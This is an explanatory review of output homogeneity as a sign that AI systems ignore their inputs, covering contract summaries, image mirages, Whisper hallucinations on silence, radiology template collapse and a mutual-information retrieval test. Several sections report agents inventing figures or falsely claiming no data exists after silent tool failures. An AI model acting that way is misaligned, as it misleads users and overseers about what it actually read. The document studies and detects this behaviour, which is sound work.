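# Output homogeneity across distinct inputs as a signal of ungrounded generation

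## What it means for an output to depend on its input

Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, are used to summarize documents, describe medical scans and report on the contents of files. Their output is nearly always fluent, even when it does not depend on the document or scan. An output is grounded if its content comes from the input, and ungrounded if the system would have produced much the same text without that input. A reader usually cannot tell from a single output whether it is grounded, but a reader with many outputs can also check how similar they are. Output homogeneity is similarity, in wording or in content, among the outputs a system gives to different inputs.

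Suppose a company runs eight supplier contracts through a summarizing pipeline, and the summaries differ only in the names of the parties. Each describes a services agreement with a twelve-month term, thirty days' notice to terminate, and liability capped at the fees paid. A lawyer reading them has reason to be uneasy, but cannot tell what happened without opening the contracts. The contracts may never have reached the model, they may have reached it but had no effect on what it wrote, or the company may have signed all eight on the same form.

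### Three causes of sameness

A contract may not reach the model because an upload fails, a file reader returns an empty page, or a server refuses access. A model asked to summarize the missing contract often writes a summary anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior with images. They asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures in 20 categories, without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included the extra instructions common in benchmark testing. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage, a term that also suits a confident answer about a blank or unrelated image.

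Agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, have the same problem with data. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined web services that agents use as tools, and what the agents told users when a query silently returned nothing. In 12% of these silent failures, the answer contained a made-up figure; one model replied from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. In another 41%, the agent falsely reported that there was nothing to find, and several of one model's answers were identical, containing only the character 0.

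When part of the input is missing, outputs can still differ from one another. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' tools in 2,100 runs and compared each final answer with the known correct one. Depending on the model, 6–26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Among types of failure, the rate was highest, at 38%, when a tool returned part of the data as if it were the whole. When the operating system refused access outright, the rate was 15%, and in 78% of those runs the agent gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable. In one truncated case, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had summed only the half of the rows it received. Because the total depended on those rows, eight truncated files would give eight different wrong totals, and comparing them for similarity would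 not reveal the error.

The second possibility is that the model receives the input but ignores it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a stock model that was given the same question with the right image, a blank image, and a real but unrelated image of the right kind. It answered in all three cases, as though it had filled in the picture from the question. Models often ignore documents only in part. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts and had six models predict its effect from the rest of the contract, choosing among four options. The models were right 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman then had the contracts redrafted so that a deal favouring the buyer now favoured the seller, and kept the questions the same. Accuracy fell to 60%. Some answers had changed with the text, while others still matched what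 contracts of that type usually provide.

Outputs can also be similar because their inputs are similar. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) notes that share purchase agreements, the contracts by which one company buys another, often consist of very similar blocks of text that differ only in details such as the price. It cites an estimate that in international acquisitions, about half of the text of the provisions changes little or not at all from deal to deal. Accurate summaries of eight such agreements should therefore look alike, apart from the price and other negotiated terms, and it would be more surprising if they were strikingly different.

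Each cause needs a different response. Retraining the model wastes a lot of money if the problem was a broken file reader, and may make the model worse if the contracts really were alike.

### Ungrounded is not the same as wrong

An ungrounded output can still be correct, because "ungrounded" describes where a text came from, not whether it fits the facts. If most supplier contracts require thirty days' notice, a generic summary that includes thirty days' notice will usually be right, through knowledge of the market rather than of the particular contract.

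Arbel and Hoffman measured how often models answer correctly without seeing the text. In one version of their experiment, they gave the models only a contract's title, told them that the contract was not attached because of a user error, and asked for their best inference. The models still picked the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Accuracy varied widely between contracts. Removing the text did not reduce accuracy for a lawyer's contingency-fee agreement or a contract to supply bottles. For a performing artist's booking contract, accuracy dropped almost to chance, apparently because the deal had unusual terms.

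A larger set of 119 recent contracts gave a similar result. This time the models saw the rest of the text, and they predicted the hidden clause correctly 93.6% of the time when it matched the usual market or legal default and 59.8% of the time when it reversed that default. A model sorted the clauses into defaults and departures, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. A model reciting boilerplate would have scored close to zero on the reversals, so the predictions must have depended partly on the text. But stock answers that work for ordinary clauses often fail on unusual ones, which are the clauses a lawyer most needs a summary to catch.

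Accuracy is a poor test of grounding for the same reason. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six widely used tests of visual understanding without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. An operator who spot-checks summaries for errors could take a long time to discover that the model was not receiving the contracts.

Researchers use "grounding" in more than one sense. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. This test compares a text with a document, regardless of how the text was produced. A stock sentence about confidentiality passes for every contract with a confidentiality clause, even one the model never received. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly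 Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a response must use all the facts in the source that the question requires and add nothing from elsewhere. It splits the source and the response into single-fact sentences, then scores how many of the response's facts appear in the source and how many of the required facts appear in the response. A stock summary would lose marks for every unusual term it left out. But the score still compares two texts, so a fact the model supplied from memory counts in its favour if the source also contains it.

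*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in systems that retrieve passages and cite them. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the passage to produce the statement. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

A source can support an answer that does not depend on it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. Their baseline model switched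 its citation to planted text in this way for about 14% of statements on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. That model is small, with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

When the question is whether a system ignored its input, the relevant sense of "grounded" is that the output depends on the input, meaning that it would have been different if the input had been different. Asadi and colleagues write that, by definition, a system is not grounding its reasoning in an image if removing the image does not meaningfully change its responses.

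### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory can be used to measure dependence. Let X be the input, here one of the eight contracts, and Y the output summary. The entropy of the output, H(Y), is an observer's uncertainty about which summary will appear, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty resolved by a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely summaries takes three such questions, so the entropy is 3 bits. In general, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of summary y.

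Now tell the observer which contract went in. Whatever uncertainty remains is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). It measures within-input variation, the differences that would appear if one ran the same contract through the system again and again. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing the contract reduced the uncertainty. Putting the pieces back together gives an identity:

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

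The variety in a system's outputs therefore has two parts, one that comes from differences between inputs and one that remains even when the input is fixed. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it equally measures how much information a summary gives about which contract it came from. It is zero exactly when the summary gives no such information.

Four imaginary systems show how the parts can combine. Each receives one of eight different contracts, all equally likely. The last column gives the chance that someone who knows how the system behaves would identify the right contract from the summary alone.

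| System | Total variety H(Y) | Within-input variation H(Y\|X) | Mutual information I(X;Y) | Chance of naming the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one fixed text for every contract | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 in 8 |
| B: one of eight stock texts, drawn at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 in 8 |
| C: a separate text for each contract | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 8 in 8 |
| D: four contracts share a stock text, four get their own | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 5 in 8 |

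We can identify only System A immediately by comparing outputs. In System D, the stock text appears half the time and contributes ½ × 1 bit to the output entropy, and each of the other four texts appears one time in eight and contributes ⅛ × 3 bits, for a total of 2 bits. Nothing in D is random, so all 2 bits are mutual information between input and output.

System B shows that low homogeneity does not prove grounding. Its outputs have the same total entropy as C's but are unrelated to the contracts. Repeats would still expose B in a single batch of eight, since random draws from eight texts produce only about five different ones on average. But if B had a thousand stock texts, a batch of eight would contain a repeat less than 3% of the time, and the mutual information would still be zero.

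Real models do behave like B. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image that did not exist, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, changing only the random seed. The answers included normal findings, heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas, with no image to account for any of the differences. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) use the same identity in *RAGEN-2* and found a related pattern in agents under training, which they named template collapse. The agents drift towards stock reasoning that varies in wording but does not depend on the problem.

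If X stands for what the contracts contain, mutual information cannot exceed the variety among the contracts, so eight identical contracts would give zero bits even with a perfect summarizer. You also cannot tell from the score alone whether summaries repeat because the contracts are the same or for some other reason. The four contracts that share a summary in D may really be on one form, in which case 2 bits is the most that any accurate and consistent system could reach. If they are different, half of the summaries are stock, but the score is still 2 bits.

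The other limit is that the score depends on what counts as the output. The lawyer's eight summaries differed only in the names of the parties, which a model could have picked up from the file names. Compared as whole texts, the summaries score the full 3 bits, like system C's outputs, but compared only on what they state about term, notice and liability, they score zero, like system A's. One identifying detail in each summary is enough to reach the maximum, so a high score shows only that some information about the input reached the output.

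A prompt can have several parts, and an answer may depend on the question while ignoring the image beside it. *MIRL* (2026) measures how uncertain the model is about each word of a description, given the question and the preceding words, first without the image and then with it. The difference, averaged over the description, is the image's contribution. A low value suggests that the model is relying on what such descriptions usually contain.

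### Where the detection methods part

Nobody can calculate the probability of every summary a model might write, so in practice people look for an ignored input indirectly. They can compare outputs across a batch and treat unusual resemblance between answers to different inputs as a warning. In a retrieval test, they try to identify which of several candidate inputs an output came from, and success no better than chance means that the output carries no trace of its input. In counterfactual perturbation, they change the input deliberately and check whether the output changes as it should. They can also sample the same input several times and look for content that changes between runs, on the theory that invented details are less stable than ones the model has read. For an agent, they can check the execution trace, the log of tool calls and their results, to see what text entered the model's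 context.

People who favour one or another of these disagree about how often sameness misleads, either by causing false alarms over contracts that really are alike or by missing a system like B. They also disagree about what an operator can run on a live pipeline that has no reference answers (known correct outputs).

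## The case for treating repeated outputs as a warning

The simplest way to look for ignored inputs is to search a batch for different inputs that produced the same output. An operator can do this by sorting the saved outputs, without consulting reference answers, accessing the model, or examining the inputs.

Repeated outputs are evidence that a model ignored its inputs if repeats are more common when it ignores its inputs than when it uses them. There are good reasons to expect this. Two different contracts rarely have the same correct summary word for word, because long summaries can differ in many places. A model that ignores the contract will tend to write whatever is most probable for a document of that kind, which is the same for every contract.

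### What a network predicts when the input tells it nothing

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a single constant instead. For each network, they worked out the best prediction it could make if it had to give the same answer to every input:

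f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data, and L is the loss, the penalty for predicting f when the answer is yᵢ. The input does not appear in the formula. Kang and colleagues call f* the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, it is how common each label was in training. If 70% of the training scans were healthy, for example, it would give any scan a 70% chance of being healthy. On eight datasets, with three loss functions, predictions moved closer to this constant as the inputs became less like the training data.

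Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's signal by learned weights and adds a fixed number, called a bias. The weights respond to the directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies largely outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output came close to the optimal constant. They showed this mechanism in small image networks, and only one of their eight datasets was text. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network.

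Some networks extend a trend to increasingly extreme values instead of returning a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the constant is in some respects more dangerous, since a plausible middling value causes less suspicion than an absurd one. This is true of a single prediction, but in a batch the same value recurs, and an operator who compares outputs may notice it.

Language models can show a similar drift. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that differed only in the answers attached to unfamiliar questions. As the multiple-choice test questions became more unfamiliar, one copy's predictions approached an even spread over A, B, C and D, and another's approached 50% B and 50% C. In each case, this was the mix of answers in the copy's unfamiliar training examples. In another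 version of the experiment, one reward scheme led the model to guess randomly on unfamiliar questions and another led it to abstain. A model's fallback response therefore depends partly on how its developers train it, and that response can be to abstain.

The text can vary even when the probabilities stay the same. If the model always picks the most probable next word, it writes the same thing every time. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, two ungrounded outputs match with probability Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the probability of output y. This probability is one in two for the copy that settled on B and C, and one in four for the even spread.

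Repeats become much easier to detect as the batch grows. Among n outputs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is n(n−1)/2 × Σ p(y)². The imaginary system with a thousand stock texts could go undetected in a batch of eight, which has only 28 pairs. A batch of a thousand has 499,500 pairs, and about 500 of them will match. An operator with a year of saved outputs can therefore catch a system whose repeats would not show up in an afternoon's sample.

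### Fallbacks in language models

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues studied what language models do when they run out of knowledge (*From Loops to Oops*, 2024). They asked models to list 25 facts on topics with far fewer than 25 correct answers, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. The models repeated earlier items, wrote patterned text with small changes, or invented new items. Smaller models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. On a set of questions about made-up subjects, such as a nonexistent manga artist, invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) also generally shifted models from repetition toward invention.

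With more random sampling, models also invented facts instead of repeating themselves. Ivgi and colleagues point out that this makes the problem harder to see, because invented facts are less obvious than loops.

Ivgi and colleagues found repetition within a single output. They did not check whether a model gives the same invented titles for ten different imaginary artists, so their results, though sometimes cited as evidence that ungrounded outputs repeat, don't show repetition across inputs. If anything, they suggest that checking for exact repeats will become less useful as models improve, because a model that invents fluently can produce more varied answers.

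Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because training and most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. A model may make the same guess each time, but it doesn't always. As described above, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wide range of diagnoses for images that did not exist. The best evidence for repeated outputs comes from narrower systems, where researchers could run very large batches.

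### Repeated translations

Machine translation systems sometimes produce a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the original. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) give the example of a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections, which a model translated as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". They suspected that such output comes from training data in which a translation is paired with the wrong original, and they tested this by adding bad data on purpose.

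The experiment added 21,000 false pairs to a clean training set of about 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, making the false pairs about 12% of the total. One version paired each of just 21 target sentences with 1,000 unrelated source sentences. A model can only fit such data by learning to produce the same sentence regardless of the source. The model was then tested on 21 source sentences it had never seen. Translating from German to English, it hallucinated on nine of them, and eight of the nine outputs were exact copies of a sentence from its training data. It translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a football player's comment on a victory. The model trained on clean data did not hallucinate on any of the 21.

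The effect was weaker from English to German, with two hallucinations in 21, both copies. The damage didn't show up much in either direction in BLEU, the usual quality score, which measures overlap with human translations. On the German-to-English test set, BLEU fell only from 33.65 to 33.26, so someone monitoring average quality would have had little reason to worry.

Other kinds of bad data led to other symptoms. When Raunak and colleagues paired each of 21,000 sources with a different unrelated target, the German-to-English model hallucinated on seven of the 21 test sentences, but none of its outputs copied a training sentence. When they gave each of 21 sources 1,000 different targets, the model mostly produced loops, repeating the same few words within a sentence. Exact repeats across inputs are therefore a symptom of one particular fault in the data, and a model can be ungrounded without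 producing them.

Raunak and colleagues used these results to build an estimator that needs no reference translations. It translates every source sentence in a large collection, and a separate multilingual model scores how close each translation is in meaning to its source. The estimator flags a translation as a probable hallucination if its score is in the lowest 1% and several different sentences in the collection received that same translation. It also flags translations in the lowest 1% that loop, meaning that a four-word sequence occurs at least two more times in the translation than any four-word sequence does in the source.

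Both conditions are necessary because repeats are common in good translations. Raunak and colleagues ran the estimator on the original training pairs, then on their models' translations of the same sentences. They generated these translations for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

| Where the translations came from | Shared by several sources | Also in the lowest 1% for similarity |
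|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 1,900 | 41 |
| Model with clean training data | 2,310 | 120 |
| Model with 21,000 unrelated one-off pairs | 2,394 | 118 |
| Model with 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 sources | 3,090 | 688 |

Only about 2% of the repeats in the original data were suspect. Most of the rest were presumably harmless, such as different ways of saying thank you. For the model with the 21 repeated targets, 22% of the repeats were suspect. The comparison with the clean model is more informative than either percentage. The faulty model produced 780 more repeated translations than the clean one, and 568 more suspect ones. An operator who knows the normal rate of repeats can learn a lot from a sudden rise, even without the similarity score.

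The estimator counts only sentences in the lowest 1%, so it could never have reported more than 1,600 of the 160,000 sentences. In a larger test, Raunak and colleagues had models translate a million English sentences into German to create artificial training data, which raised the limit to 10,000. The model with the 21 repeated targets produced 176,184 shared translations, of which 7,280 were suspect. The model with one-off false pairs, which had copied nothing in the small test, produced 7,592, of which 5,009 were suspect. A larger batch would be expected to contain more repeats, but Raunak and colleagues did not run the clean model on the million sentences, so there is no normal rate for comparison.

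In all these counts, a similarity model determined which translations were suspect. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) later tested the same rule against human annotations. *SALTED* (2022) dropped the similarity score and required stronger repetition instead. It flagged an output if at least five source sentences, all of different lengths, had the same translation. The length condition makes it less likely that the sources are trivial variants of each other. This version found five hallucinations in Microsoft's commercial translator, which had produced no loops.

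It is less clear how well the check works on translations by large language models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found that 60–80% of the hallucinations in its data were loops under the four-word rule. Loops are repetition within a single output, so a program can find them without a batch. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models fail in different ways from older translation systems, for instance by writing in the wrong language or continuing after the translation is complete. None of this rules out repeats across inputs, but the counts from 2021 may not apply to these models.

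### What Whisper hears in silence

Speech recognition offers a cleaner test, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. Any text a model produces for one must be ungrounded. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, including street noise, animal sounds, static and pure silence. They had already removed all files tagged as speech, singing or music. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

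The 121,378 hallucinations included only 41,231 different texts. Just 1,270 texts appeared more than once, and these made up 67.08% of all hallucinations. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter, and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Some were subtitle credits. Barański and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's training on video transcripts, in which such phrases are common. As the theory predicts, when there is no speech to transcribe, the model often writes what is most likely in transcripts in general.

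The sound in a recording had limited influence on the text that Whisper hallucinated. When Barański and colleagues shortened or extended recordings, fewer than a third of the hallucinations matched the text that Whisper had produced for the original. The hallucination rate rose from 12% of files at 10 seconds to 62% at 30 seconds. At 30 seconds, 85% of the hallucinations were among the 30 most common texts, compared with 47% at 10 seconds. The outputs did show some traces of the input, since "meow" was among the 15 most frequent.

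The remaining 33% of hallucinations, nearly 40,000 texts, each appeared only once in more than 300,000 runs. A search for exact repeats would have missed all of them, even though Whisper was running without random sampling, the most favorable setting for finding repeats.

Barański and colleagues turned the frequent texts into a filter, the Bag of Hallucinations. A text goes on the list if it appeared more than four times in the runs without speech and is improbable as ordinary English, according to a simple language model. The second rule keeps phrases that people really say off the list, but it also excludes "thank you", the most common hallucination. The program removes loops from each new transcript, then deletes any phrases on the list. As an optional safeguard, it can align a suspect phrase with the audio to check whether the sounds fit.

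The filter was tested on speech with added stretches of noise from a new collection. The measure was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. It can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words. The results below are for noise placed before or after the speech.

| Treatment | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 17.1% |
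| Cutting out audio without speech before transcription | 8.0% |
| Both | 6.5% |

The filter produces a large improvement, but not all of it comes from the list. In the untreated transcripts, 71% of the hallucinations that the program detected contained loops and 47% contained listed phrases. Barański and colleagues did not report the effect of the list alone. They found no detectable hallucinations after filtering, but this result was guaranteed because the detector looks for the same loops and phrases that the filter removes.

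*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) rebuilt the phrase filter and had much less success. On three collections of recordings without speech, the filter reduced the share of recordings left with any text from 44.25% to 38.75%, from 76.08% to 75.41%, and from 21.35% to 18.11%. The phrase list came from a development set of only 1,200 clips, on which Whisper hallucinated about 500 times, so it must have lacked many phrases that a list from 300,000 files would include. The stricter measure also matters, because a transcript with one word left still counts as a failure.

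Running a speech detector before transcription lowered the average to 5.24% in the same comparison. The list of frequent phrases is probably more useful to an operator for detecting problems than for fixing them. If "thanks for watching" starts to appear in a hospital's dictated notes, someone should check the microphones rather than just delete the phrase, which would hide the problem.

### The same report for hundreds of scans

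Researchers who build systems to write radiology reports have worried about repetition for years. Older systems tended to repeat phrases from their training data where they didn't belong. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an early measure of the problem, the Unique Index, which divides the number of different reports a model generates by the number of different reports radiologists wrote for the same test set. A model that produces 100 different reports where radiologists wrote 500 scores 0.2.

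The index does not measure how the repeats are distributed. A model could use each of its 100 reports equally often, or use one for nearly every patient, and the score would be the same.

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough study of systems that describe three-dimensional chest CT scans. CT-CHAT wrote exactly the same report, describing a normal chest, for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%). The radiologists' most common report appeared 13 times (0.8%). Another system, SAMF, covered 80% of the scans with six different reports, whereas the radiologists used 1,204.

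Maye-Lasserre and colleagues call this template collapse, a name other researchers also use for stock text that varies in wording. Some of the 452 patients may well have had normal chests, in which case their reports were right. Radiologists also phrase the same finding in different ways, so even a perfect system with a fixed style would repeat itself more than they do. To show that the repetition was a sign of a worse problem, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues had to measure what the reports left out.

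The researchers used a program to mark which of 18 findings each report mentioned. From these marks they calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of reported findings that are really there) with recall (the share of real findings that the report mentions). They also calculated recall separately for the rarest quarter of the findings. Pericardial effusion, fluid around the heart, was present in 112 scans. CT-CHAT's reports mentioned it for one of those scans and SAMF's for none.

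Variety of wording was measured by the entropy of word pairs. If H is the entropy in bits of all the two-word sequences in a system's reports, then 2^H is the number of equally common word pairs that would give the same entropy. A system that recycles a few templates gets a low number even if it occasionally uses an unusual word. Another measure, Normal Bias Similarity, compares the meaning of each generated report with the average of real reports on healthy patients. CT-CHAT scored 0.877, where 1 would be a perfect match, but there is no score for the radiologists' own reports, so it is hard to know how high is too high.

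| Source of the reports | Share of the most common report | Different reports | Effective word pairs | Recall on rare findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.8% | 96.9% | 2,402 | – | – |
| SAMF | 20.8% | 1.2% | 271 | 0% | 0.097 |
| CT-CHAT | 28.9% | 20.1% | 392 | 3.5% | 0.189 |
| Reg2RG | 0.3% | 95.3% | 528 | 8.8% | 0.185 |
| HULU-Med | 0.7% | 99.2% | 1,393 | 5.8% | 0.194 |
| CLarGen | 1.8% | 69.8% | 1,826 | 62.8% | 0.486 |

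Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built CLarGen as a remedy. It separates detecting disease from writing the report. A detector estimates the probability of each of the 18 findings from the scan. The system then retrieves five real reports on patients with similar scans and findings, and a medical language model writes the new report from the list of findings and these examples. The language model never receives the scan, and the researchers did not train it on this dataset, so it could not learn from the data that a normal report is usually a safe guess.

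In a validation test, CLarGen reported an average of 5.25 findings per scan when only 3.43 were present, and its precision was lower than CT-CHAT's. But it is far better at finding disease, and it almost never gives different scans the same default report.

One experiment by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues helps to show that the collapsed systems were ignoring information rather than lacking it. They tried three image encoders, the components that turn a scan into numbers. A simple classifier using the encoders' output had an F1 of 0.385 with the weakest encoder and 0.512 with the strongest. A conventional report generator using the same three encoders stayed between 0.184 and 0.193, so hardly any of the better information reached its reports. The likely reason is that most findings are absent from most scans, so a system that learns by predicting the next word of a report does well by describing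 a normal chest.

Standard text scores would not have revealed this. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the radiologist's wording, CT-CHAT scored 0.382 and CLarGen only 0.298. Real reports are full of routine sentences about normal organs, so the stock report shares many phrases with them.

The results for SAMF and CT-CHAT make a very strong case for checking for repeats, since sorting the reports would have revealed the problem within minutes. Reg2RG would have passed that check because 95% of its reports were distinct, although its 528 effective word pairs suggest that it was rearranging a small stock of phrases. HULU-Med's problem is harder to detect. It produced more distinct reports than the radiologists did, which would give it a Unique Index slightly above 1, but it still missed 94% of the rare findings, and its F1 was almost the same as CT-CHAT's.

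## The case for matching each output back to its input

Comparing outputs with one another misses systems like HULU-Med, whose reports were varied but unreliable. A retrieval test instead checks each output against the inputs. Even if a summary's wording is original, a summary that fits all eight contracts equally well contains nothing specific to its own contract.

The test is also more tolerant of legitimate repetition. Accurate summaries of two contracts written on the same standard form may share nine sentences out of ten, but a reader can still match each summary to its contract if the tenth sentence gives a different price in each.

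### Scoring every output under every input

Wang and colleagues designed a retrieval test that needs no human reader and no second model. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text it wrote for some other input. Suppose the model has summarized contract A. An engineer can give it contract B and calculate how probable the same summary would have been. Doing this for every combination of output and input gives a matrix of scores:

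L_ij = log p(Z_i | X_j)

Z_i is the text the model wrote for input i, and X_j is any input in the batch. The matrix below is an invented example with three contracts. Its entries are base-2 logarithms, so −20 means a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Probabilities this small are normal, because even a good summary is one of a huge number of possible texts.

| Summary written for | Score under A | Score under B | Score under C | Best match |
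|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | −20 | −22 | −22 | A |
| Contract B | −30 | −20 | −30 | B |
| Contract C | −20 | −22 | −22 | A |

Retrieval accuracy is the share of outputs that score highest under their own input. Here it is two out of three, while chance level is one out of three. For a batch of P inputs, chance level is 1/P, or 1.56% for 64 inputs.

A second score also takes the margin into account. It compares an output's score under its own input with its score under the mixture, meaning the average probability across all inputs in the batch:

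difference = L_ii − log₂[(1/P) Σ_j 2^(L_ij)]

For the first summary, the average of 2⁻²⁰, 2⁻²² and 2⁻²² is 2⁻²¹, so the difference is −20 − (−21) = 1 bit. The second summary is far more probable under its own contract than under the others, and its difference is 1.58 bits. The third fits contract A better than its own, which gives −1 bit. The three differences average 0.53 bits, a rough estimate of the mutual information between contracts and summaries. Wang and colleagues divide each difference by the length of the text. When monitoring training, they also rescale the result and smooth it over time.

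If all three summaries had been stock text, the scores within each row would have been equal. A common phrasing might score −20 under every contract and an unusual one −35, but the difference within each row would still be zero. The test can therefore detect stock text even when its wording varies.

The mixture always includes the output's own input, so the difference can never exceed log₂ P, where P is the number of inputs. This limit is 1.58 bits for three inputs and 6 bits for 64, no matter how much of a long contract the summary covers.

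Models may also use stock text only some of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model replaces its usual output with text that doesn't depend on the input on a random fraction α of its runs, the true mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its earlier value. If a summarizer does this on 40% of its runs, the mutual information falls by at least 40%.

### Template collapse in agents under training

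Wang and colleagues built the test for agents that learn by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program rewards the result, and training makes the reasoning and actions of the better attempts more likely. Engineers usually monitor the reward and the entropy of the agent's reasoning, because falling entropy can mean that the agent has become repetitive. But they measure entropy across attempts at the same problem, and this within-input variation can stay high while mutual information falls. Within-input entropy and mutual information together define four regimes.

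| | Low mutual information | High mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| High within-input variation | Template collapse: varied reasoning that does not depend on the problem | Diverse reasoning: varied and specific to the problem |
| Low within-input variation | Low-entropy collapse: nearly the same reasoning every time | Compressed reasoning: one settled line of reasoning for each problem |

In the earlier examples, the imaginary summarizer that draws stock texts at random is in template collapse, and the one with a single fixed text is in low-entropy collapse. An engineer who watches entropy alone would notice only the low-entropy collapse.

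Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The seven tasks included mathematics, online shopping, programming and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. At each training step, the agent made 16 attempts at each of eight problems. In ordinary training, retrieval accuracy fell early, before the success rate did, while entropy remained high, so the retrieval test showed a problem when the usual measures did not.

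Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different training settings. Their best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, a modest correlation that accounts for about 15% of the variation in the runs' success rankings. For the entropy measures, the correlation was between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. The runs also differed in how strongly they applied a remedy that tended to raise both success and mutual information, which may have contributed to the +0.39 correlation.

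Checking the format of the outputs was no substitute for matching them to their inputs. Some runs had low mutual information even though nearly all of their outputs followed the required format. An agent can put its reasoning between the right tags and still write the same reasoning for every puzzle.

### Why training can remove the input's influence

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to weak reward signals. Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to A_g = R_g − R̄, where R_g is the reward for that attempt and R̄ is the average reward for all attempts at the same problem. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every A_g is zero, and the agent learns nothing about which reasoning suits the problem.

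The training objective also includes two regularization terms, one that penalizes the agent for moving too far from the original model and one that rewards varied output. Neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the problem. When rewards barely differ, these terms make up most of the update and push the agent towards text that is fluent and varied but unspecific. The size of the task-related part of the update is at most C√Var(R | X), where Var(R | X) is the variance of rewards for one problem and C depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues measured both parts, the task-related part grew with reward variance and the regularization stayed about the same.

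They then tested the explanation by sorting Sokoban problems into quarters by reward variance and training a separate agent on each quarter.

| Problems used in training | Success rate | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

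The mutual-information score fell steadily and success roughly halved, while entropy followed no such pattern. This is good evidence that reward variance affects both success and input dependence, although there was only one agent per quarter. It is weaker evidence that losing input dependence causes failure, because a poor reward signal could reduce input dependence and success separately.

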